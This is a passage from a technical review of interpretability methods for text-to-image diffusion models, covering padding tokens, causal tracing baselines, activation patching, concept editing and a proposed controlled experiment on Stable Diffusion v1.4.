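1. Run the full prompt and an all-padding prompt side by side.
2. Choose which text positions to keep, either the prompt's words or its padding.
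3. Before each attention block, at every denoising step, replace the other text positions with the clean pads for that layer.
4. Compare the resulting image with the prompt and with the image from the full prompt.

Replacing the text tokens only once, before the first block, might not keep their positions empty. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that when a diffusion transformer generated an image from an empty prompt, individual padding tokens attended to distinct regions of the picture. Clean padding tokens can therefore acquire image content once denoising begins.

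The table gives the CLIP scores for FLUX-schnell. The recovery columns are calculated from them, with clean pads as 0 and the full prompt as 1.

| Text positions kept | Score against prompt | Recovery | Score against full-prompt image | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt tokens | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| All padding | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| First 20% of padding | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
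| Second 20% of padding | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| None (clean pads) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |

The padding alone recovers about half of the prompt's effect, even though images generated from the words alone match the prompt as well as images generated from the full text. Removing the padding does change some of the picture, but an experimenter who measured only the score against the prompt, and not the score against the original image, would miss this.

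*Padding Tone* interprets the padding as "registers", scratch storage that the network writes to in one layer and reads from in another. The example images suggest that this storage holds information about appearance more than meaning. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cozy living room, the padding alone produced a cozy style but did not match the prompt well. For "two dogs writing poetry", it kept some visual features but lost the writing.

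The experiment shows that the padding holds usable content, but not how the content got there. The paper's notation suggests that the kept padding comes from the full-prompt run, where it could have received information from both the words and the emerging image. Two later studies suggest different answers about which source matters.

Li and colleagues traced how the five template tokens in Qwen-Image pick up an object's identity. They used a distilled version of the model to generate an apple in a single denoising step. When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the words, the apple remained. It disappeared when they blocked attention to the image in the first two blocks, but blocking it in the first block alone had little effect. They conclude that the words put the object into the image vectors in the first block, and that the template tokens read it from there in the second.

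If this holds in ordinary runs of Qwen-Image, replacing only the words' vectors in a later block would leave information about the apple in the template positions. The experimenter might then conclude that the block does not use the prompt. Patching the entire text sequence avoids this mistake.

*QK-Edit* (2026) instead found that removing the text positions' attention to the image in FLUX had a negligible effect on the result, whereas FLUX could not produce a proper image when its image positions could no longer attend to the text. The paper describes the removal as setting the query-key products to zero. If this happens before the softmax, which turns the products into attention weights, text positions still give the image some attention, because $e^0 = 1$. The difference from Qwen-Image may therefore come from the intervention as well as the model.

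*Images Talk Back* (2026) describes a cleaner way to separate the two sources in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. After the ordinary attention operation, it changes the text output as follows:

$$O_{\text{text}} \leftarrow O_{\text{text}} + (a-1)\,A_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}\,V_{\text{image}}$$

Here $A_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}$ holds the weights with which text positions attend to the image, and $V_{\text{image}}$ holds the image values. Setting $a$ to 0 removes the image's contribution to the text positions but leaves all the attention weights unchanged. Repeating the padding experiment with $a=0$ would show how much of the padding's content comes from the words alone. The studies described here do not report this experiment.

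### Padding length as a hidden corruption

If FLUX uses padding as storage, shortening the padding leaves the network with less storage even when every word stays the same. *Padding Tone* compared images generated with the default padding and with none. Stable Diffusion XL gave consistent results, but FLUX without padding often missed details. For "a boy visiting a zoo", it drew vague animal shapes or hybrids, such as a cross between a giraffe and a horse, while the animals looked more coherent with padding. The evidence is example images, without scores.

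Padding also takes part in the competition for attention. Suppose that, before normalisation, an image position gives "dog" a weight of 100, each padding token a weight of 1 and everything else a total of 1,000. With 504 padding tokens, "dog" receives

$$\frac{100}{100+1000+504} \approx 6.2\%$$

of the attention. With no padding, it receives 9.1 per cent. The word's share rises by almost half, although the prompt has not changed. These weights are invented.

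Li, Yang and colleagues studied attention sinks, which are positions that consistently receive a disproportionate share of attention. In FLUX.1-dev, the last text position, 511, was among the five strongest sinks in 23.06 per cent of the attention heads they analysed. This position holds a padding token unless the prompt fills all 512 positions, so using a shorter sequence removes it. Removing it may not damage the image, because disturbing some of the sink positions had only a limited effect on the diffusion models' scores.

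The clean, corrupted and restored runs should therefore use the same total text length, usually the model's default. Replacing "dog" with "pelican" changes the number of padding tokens by only two, but changing the pipeline's maximum length can add or remove hundreds. In FLUX, changing the maximum length also moves every image position, because the image follows the text in the sequence. Activations saved at one length then won't line up with a run at another.

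### Padding in models with language-model encoders

Newer generators do not always pad a prompt to a fixed length. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Qwen-Image, the text sequence for "An apple" contained seven tokens, two for the words and five from the chat template. A prompt run alone in this way has no padding to corrupt. In a batch of prompts with different lengths, however, the shorter ones normally need padding, and the result can depend on whether the model masks it.

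The studies discussed here do not report whether Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 or Z-Image masks padding during denoising. An experimenter can test this by generating an image from a short prompt alone, then again in a batch with a longer prompt, using the same starting noise for the short prompt. If the image changes by more than rounding error, the padding is probably affecting it. A more direct test is to replace the padding vectors with random values just before the first block. If the mask is complete, the image should stay the same.

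## How the choice of baseline changes what is localized

Noise tracing and prompt swaps seem to give opposite answers about early Stable Diffusion models. In 2023, Basu and colleagues added noise to the subject and found that layers throughout the UNet could restore an attribute, but few of these were cross-attention layers. When Basu and colleagues swapped prompts in 2024, they found that two or three adjacent cross-attention layers control a style or an object. The difference in corruption is an obvious possible explanation, but the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

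### What differs besides the corruption

The table compares these two experiments with the keyword swaps of Staniszewski and colleagues.

| | Noise tracing, 2023 | LocoGen, 2024 | Keyword swaps, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Gaussian noise on the subject | A generic term, another object or a person's name | Another keyword |
| Run that receives the change | Corrupted | Clean | Clean |
| What the experimenter replaces | A layer's activations | A layer's text input | A layer's text input, or its text keys and values |
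| Layers searched | All 70 UNet layers | Cross-attention only | Cross-attention or joint attention only |
| Layers changed at once | One | Two to five | One, then larger groups |
| Measure | CLIP score against the caption | CLIP score against the original or new prompt | Letters read from the image |
| Layers reported | All above a threshold | The best window | The best layer and any close to it |

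Some of the disagreement comes from differences in which layers were searched. LocoGen changes the text that a layer receives. Self-attention layers and residual blocks receive no text, so LocoGen could not have identified them under any corruption, and their absence from its results is not evidence against the 2023 tracing.

The rule for reporting layers also affects the localization result. A threshold can select forty layers or none, while LocoGen always selects one window for each attribute. If ten windows reduced the CLIP score almost equally, LocoGen would still select only the one with the lowest score. The scores for all windows, which Basu and colleagues plot for several models, are therefore better evidence of how concentrated the effect is than the selected window alone.

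The direction of the test and the number of layers changed could produce the rest of the disagreement even if the corruption had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cross-attention layers 8 and 9 each contribute 4 units of Van Gogh's style and the other 14 contribute 0.3 each, for a total of 12.2. The style becomes visible once the contributions reach some threshold. In a real model, the layers' contributions do not simply add up.

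| Threshold | Restore 8 | Restore 8 and 9 | Disturb 8 | Disturb 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.0, no style | 8.0, style returns | 8.2, style stays | 4.2, style lost |
| 9 | 4.0, no style | 8.0, no style | 8.2, style lost | 4.2, style lost |

With a threshold of 7, an experimenter finds the two layers only by restoring both or disturbing both. With a threshold of 9, restoring both still misses them, but disturbing either one is enough to find it. The corruption is the same in both cases, yet an experimenter who restores single layers concludes that cross-attention does not matter, while one who disturbs pairs finds a small control region.

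The baseline could still have contributed, since noise may cause general damage and a swap to "painting" hides layers that respond to any painting. But the published results do not separate these effects from the others in the table, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement comes from the baseline.

A fair comparison of baselines also has to keep the attribute fixed. In Stable Diffusion XL, LocoGen's window starts at layer 45 for style and layer 15 for objects, while the keyword swaps point to layers 55 to 57 for lettering. These layers differ even though all of the experiments used readable replacement prompts. Comparing a noise result for colour with a swap result for lettering would therefore reveal little about how noise and swaps differ.

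### Restoring activations may copy the picture

Another possible explanation is that noise tracing copies the clean picture's layout along with the text's contribution, because the saved activations hold both. The tracing studies described here do not test this, and the following argument is based on how the sampler works.

Let $a_l(z,c)$ be the activation of layer $l$ for latent $z$ and text embedding $c$. At a given step, the clean run has the latent $z^{\text{clean}}$ and the restored run has $z^{\text{rest}}$. With $c'$ as the corrupted text, the change that the experimenter makes by patching has two parts:

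$$a_l(z^{\text{clean}}, c) - a_l(z^{\text{rest}}, c') = \underbrace{a_l(z^{\text{clean}}, c) - a_l(z^{\text{rest}}, c)}_{\text{difference in the picture}} + \underbrace{a_l(z^{\text{rest}}, c) - a_l(z^{\text{rest}}, c')}_{\text{difference in the text}}$$

The picture part is zero at the first step, when both runs have the same latent, and can grow as the images diverge. Standard tracing always copies both parts together.

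The layer types that noise tracing identified are consistent with this concern. Zaleska and colleagues summarise earlier work on UNets as showing that cross-attention brings in meaning from the prompt, while self-attention deals more with spatial layout. If restoration works partly by copying layout, restoring self-attention layers and residual blocks should work well and restoring cross-attention layers should work poorly, which is roughly what the 2023 tracing found. The same pattern would appear if knowledge were stored outside cross-attention, so it does not settle which explanation is right.

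Staniszewski and colleagues' tests of Prompt-to-Prompt provide some indirect evidence. They found a trade-off between keeping the picture and changing the word on simple signs in Stable Diffusion 3. The trade-off also appears on more varied scenes and in DeepFloyd IF.

| Model and prompts | What they overwrote | Similarity to original image | Lettering score, new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, varied scenes | All keys and values | 0.82 | 0.29 |
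| Stable Diffusion 3, varied scenes | Text part of the keys | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| DeepFloyd IF, simple signs | All keys and values | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| DeepFloyd IF, simple signs | Text part of the keys | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Overwriting the image part kept more of the original picture and blocked more of the new word's effect, so saved activations can carry a picture from one run to another. This result does not measure how much they did so when experimenters traced Stable Diffusion v1.4 by restoring one layer's activations at a time.

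An experimenter could separate the two parts by computing the clean activation from the restored run's own latent. At every step, the experimenter would run the network an extra time on $z^{\text{rest}}$ with the clean prompt and copy the chosen layer's activation from that pass. This leaves only the text part of the difference. Only the conditional branch would need a patch, because the unconditional branch receives the same latent and the same blank text in both passes.

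With this version, restoring the UNet's first self-attention layer would change nothing at any step, because no text has reached that layer. The style would not return, although restoring the same layer brought it back in 2023.

Besides requiring extra computation, this version ignores the text's influence on earlier steps, which is legitimately part of the latent by the middle of denoising. It can show where the prompt enters the image, but not which layers later develop a style that is already there. Running both versions would show how much of a layer's effect depends on the copied picture.

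### Noise tracing on later models

Noise tracing gave less consistent results when Basu and colleagues applied it to later models in 2024.

| Model | Text encoder | Noise tracing in the UNet | Noise tracing in the text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | One CLIP encoder | Many causal layers | A single causal state |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Two CLIP encoders | About 5% of layers causal | No single causal state |
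| DeepFloyd | T5 | No strong causal state | No single causal state |

The paper describes Stable Diffusion XL inconsistently. The main text calls the distribution "extremely sparse", but an appendix caption calls it slightly sparser than in other models. If the 5 per cent figure is right, noise tracing and LocoGen find roughly equally concentrated effects in this model, since windows of three and five layers cover 4 and 7 per cent of its cross-attention layers. The comparison is loose, because the noise result counts layers of all types and the two methods may have found different ones. Still, this similarity means the contrast between spread-out and concentrated knowledge applies mainly to the early Stable Diffusion models.

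Causal tracing could also identify fewer layers in a larger network even if knowledge isn't stored in fewer places. When an experimenter restores one cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion XL, 69 others still receive the corrupted prompt, compared with 15 in v1.4. Fewer layers would then be enough on their own to recover the original output, even if many contributed to it.

Stable Diffusion XL's text encoders lack a single causal state, probably because there are two encoders and restoring one leaves the noise in the other. This explanation assumes that Basu and colleagues corrupted both. If they corrupted only one, the other still supplied the subject's name, and the image may have kept the attribute before anything was restored. Looking at the corrupted images would show which happened.

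Stable Diffusion v2.1 somewhat supports this account, because it keeps the single state despite its larger CLIP encoder. A direct test would restore the first self-attention layer at the last subject token in both of Stable Diffusion XL's encoders at once. If the attribute returned, each encoder would have a state like the one in v1.4, which restoring one encoder at a time could not reveal.

DeepFloyd has only one encoder, so it needs another explanation. The properties of T5 that may have made last-token edits fail could also affect tracing. In "a house in the style of van gogh", noise in the name can affect the vectors for "house" and "style", and restoring only "gogh" may not correct them. Basu and colleagues show attention maps in which words in this prompt attend to later ones. These maps show that information can pass from later words to earlier ones, but not how much of the style information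 does.

DeepFloyd's UNet may have no strong causal state because no single layer was sufficient, because the threshold was too high for this model, or because the noise did damage that no single layer could repair. The T5 text encoder is a less plausible explanation, since restoring a UNet layer bypasses it. Weak corruption is also less plausible if Basu and colleagues applied the same threshold rule as in 2023, because weak noise would then make too many layers count as causal.

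Both the keyword swaps and LocoGen identified layers in DeepFloyd's UNet that control the image, so the null result does not mean that no layer there matters. These experiments altered layers in a clean run, so they could reveal layers that are necessary but not sufficient. They also used different corruptions, so the DeepFloyd results do not isolate the effect of the baseline any better than the results from the early models do.

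### A controlled comparison in language models

None of the image studies described here changes the corruption while keeping everything else fixed. Zhang and Nanda did this for language models in 2023. They compared noise with a word swap in GPT-2 XL, using the same prompts, layers and measures for both, and found that the peak around layer 16 was two to five times as high with noise. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and GPT-2 XL answered 49.0 per cent of these prompts correctly on average. In the main comparison they restored five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token, and the difference remained when they tried other window sizes.

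A second experiment tested whether the type of corruption changes which components an experimenter finds, not just how strong they seem. It used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified a circuit of attention heads for this task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise to it or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They restored one head at a time and averaged the results over 500 prompts. A head counted as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean.

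The table shows how many known heads were detected with each of two measures. The probability measure is the probability of "Mary". The logit difference is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

| Heads in the known circuit | Swap, probability | Noise, probability | Swap, logit difference | Noise, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover (3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicate token (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
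| S-inhibition (4) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Negative name mover (2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Induction (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the probability measure, the two corruptions give different counts for four of the five groups. With the logit difference, they differ only for the duplicate-token heads. Both corruptions also missed important heads, so even matching results could have been incomplete.

Zhang and Nanda also examined how noise affects one head in GPT-2 small's first layer. The head normally detects that "John" has appeared before, which helps the model predict "Mary". Under noise, the head appeared harmful when measured by probability. Its attention to the first "John" had largely disappeared, and they suspect that the noise broke it because the head reads the noised embeddings directly. They found no such reversal with the swap.

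The name-mover heads, which copy a name to the output, behaved normally after a swap. On clean prompts they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58, and on swapped prompts they showed the same pattern with the two names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because a swapped prompt is an ordinary input that the model handles in its usual way. They call their evidence about broken mechanisms tentative.

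The single causal state in Stable Diffusion's text encoder may stand out partly because restoring it undoes the noise. The broken head makes this more plausible, since the causal state also lies in the first attention layer. Tracing the same encoder with a swapped name instead of noise would test this.

The size of the effect in GPT-2 does not carry over to image generators. A language model predicts the next word in a single pass, but an image generator makes dozens of passes, each changing the input to the next. A small difference between two corruptions could grow over these steps, or the sampler could smooth it out.

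### Do successful edits confirm a location?

Researchers often support a tracing result by editing the layer it identifies. Basu and colleagues did this in 2023 with DiffQuickFix, which changes the output matrix of a self-attention layer in the text encoder. A least-squares formula similar to LocoEdit's makes the last token of "Van Gogh" produce roughly the output that a neutral term would.

They tested this edit on the encoder's self-attention layers, numbered 0 to 11, and averaged the results over styles, objects and facts. The CLIP score for the removed concept fell only when they edited layer 0, the causal layer. In a test on outdated facts, layer-0 edits lowered the score for the wrong person from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised the score for the right person from 0.22 to 0.29. The CLIP scores of other concepts stayed essentially the same.

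This comparison is better evidence than a single successful edit, because the same method failed at 11 other layers. But an edit can work as well at a layer that only passes information along as at one that stores it. A later edit, like a late restoration, comes after some of the information in "Gogh" has moved to other positions. That would explain the result even if all the knowledge of Van Gogh's style were in the UNet and none were in the first layer.

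Basu and colleagues report failures that fit this reading. Their edit to remove Van Gogh's style generally held up when prompts were rephrased, but it failed on "Starry night painting", which does not mention his name. When they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris. They acknowledge that the edit does not remove concepts from the UNet, and that someone with access to the weights might be able to reintroduce a style by fine-tuning only the text encoder.

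Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, raised a more general objection. They studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, and asked whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect with noise as a recovery score. They then used the editing method ROME to make the model give a false answer, and repeated the edit at nine different layers. Their measure of success was

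$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means the edit raised this probability as far as possible.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Edits at layer 6 also worked for many facts whose strongest tracing effects were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

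ROME's uniformly high scores at all but the last tested layer weaken the correlation as evidence. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict, and the explanatory power of layer choice may come largely from failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets.

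They also tested an editing task designed to resemble tracing, in which the model receives a noised subject and the edit has to restore the correct answer. Tracing effects were related to success in this task, but the choice of layer predicted success much better, and ignoring the trace and editing an early or middle layer still worked best.

Hase and colleagues conclude that a successful edit does not show that the edit's strength follows the strength of the localization, that the edited component was necessary, or that it was the best place to edit. The layer-0 comparison in Stable Diffusion partly addresses whether it was the best place, but only for one type of layer in the text encoder. The comparison cannot show whether edit strength follows localization strength for individual prompts, because tracing identified the same state every time.

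Later work on image generators confirms that editing a different part of the model can also work. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, Basu and colleagues compared DiffQuickFix, which edits the text encoder, with LocoEdit, which edits cross-attention layers in the UNet. LocoEdit did about as well on styles, better on facts and slightly worse on objects. It also did slightly less harm to ordinary prompts. On 320 of these, style edits lowered the average CLIP score from 30.04 to 29.99 with LocoEdit and to 29.61 with DiffQuickFix. Editing either the text encoder or the UNet can therefore remove the same style, so success with one does not rule out success with the other.

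A successful edit is useful evidence that a component can control an attribute, but much weaker evidence that one baseline gives the right location and another does not, because edits at both locations may succeed.

### An experiment that varies only the corruption

The following proposed design would separate the effect of the baseline from the other differences. Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a suitable first model because it has a single text encoder and new results can be compared with those from 2023.

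1. Choose 40 prompts that name an artist, and generate a clean image of each from five seeds. Keep only prompts for which the model reliably shows the artist's style.
2. Prepare four corruptions of each prompt: noise on the name's input embeddings, a generic term, a rival artist and an empty prompt. Encode each one in full, so that the end-of-text and padding vectors do not keep the original name.
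3. For each corruption, restore one of the 70 UNet layers at a time, using the same seeds, steps, guidance and patching code.
4. Repeat the experiment in the opposite direction by putting each layer's corrupted activations into the clean run.
5. Score every image for the artist's style and for the object, using the same two texts throughout.

There are 200 combinations of prompt and seed, so four corruptions produce 800 corrupted images. Restoring each of the 70 layers separately takes another 56,000 images, and running the opposite direction as well doubles that to 112,000. The experimenter can draw new embedding noise for each seed, which gives five noise samples per prompt without requiring more images. Saving the images lets the experimenter add other measures later, which seems worthwhile given the GPT-2 results.

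The recovery scores will differ in size between corruptions because each corruption removes a different amount. The ranking of the layers is easier to compare. But two rankings can also disagree by chance, so the experimenter has to know how well each corruption agrees with itself. One way is to split the prompts into two halves and calculate

$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

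where $r_{AA}$ is the correlation between the two halves under corruption A, $r_{BB}$ is the same for corruption B, and $r_{AB}$ compares A on one half with B on the other. Suppose noise and the rival artist correlate at 0.50. If their self-correlations are 0.90 and 0.80, the adjusted value is 0.59, and the baseline has changed the ranking. If the self-correlations are only 0.55 and 0.50, the adjusted value is 0.95, and most of the disagreement is measurement error.

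Testing in both directions can help explain the original disagreement. If single cross-attention layers have weak effects when restored under all four corruptions but matter when disturbed, the direction of the test is responsible. The baseline is responsible if restoring these layers has a strong effect once a swap replaces the noise. Repeating part of the experiment with pairs of layers would control for the difference in window size, and taking clean activations from the restored run's own latent would control for the copied layout.

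The layer results don't mean much unless each of the four corruptions removes the style from the image. The corrupted image's style score should be no higher than that of images whose prompts never named the artist. If a prompt fails this check under one corruption, the experimenter should drop it from all four, so that every corruption is tested on the same prompts.

The rest of the image should stay intact. A pixel-level comparison is too strict a test, because even a small change to the prompt alters much of the picture. When Staniszewski and colleagues replaced a harmful word in 400 prompts with a harmless one throughout the network, structural similarity to the original image was only 0.66 in Stable Diffusion XL, 0.51 in Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.35 in DeepFloyd. Changing the word only in the localized layers gave 0.79, 0.70 and 0.61. A separate score for the object is more informative.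 The empty prompt will fail to preserve the rest of the image by design, so it is a useful contrast with the other three.

Restoring all layers at once should reproduce the clean image, apart from rounding. The clean and restored runs start from the same latent, so restoring every layer gives the same prediction and the same next latent, and this repeats at every later step. If the images differ, the code has missed a layer, a guidance branch or some other route by which the text affects the image. Overwriting a corrupted run's activations with its own saved copies should leave the image unchanged.

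The last check compares the selected layers with random ones. When Zaleska and colleagues steered images towards Barack Obama, using random layers worked about half the time, so the success rate of the selected layers would have been misleading by itself. Using random layers also kept the images closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.932 compared with 0.893 for the selected layers.

The random layers should be of the same type as the selected ones. The experimenter should select layers on one half of the prompts and test them on the other, because testing them on the same prompts would make the best layer look better than it is. If all 70 layers had no effect and each average score had a standard error of 0.005, the highest score would still be about 0.012 above zero by chance.
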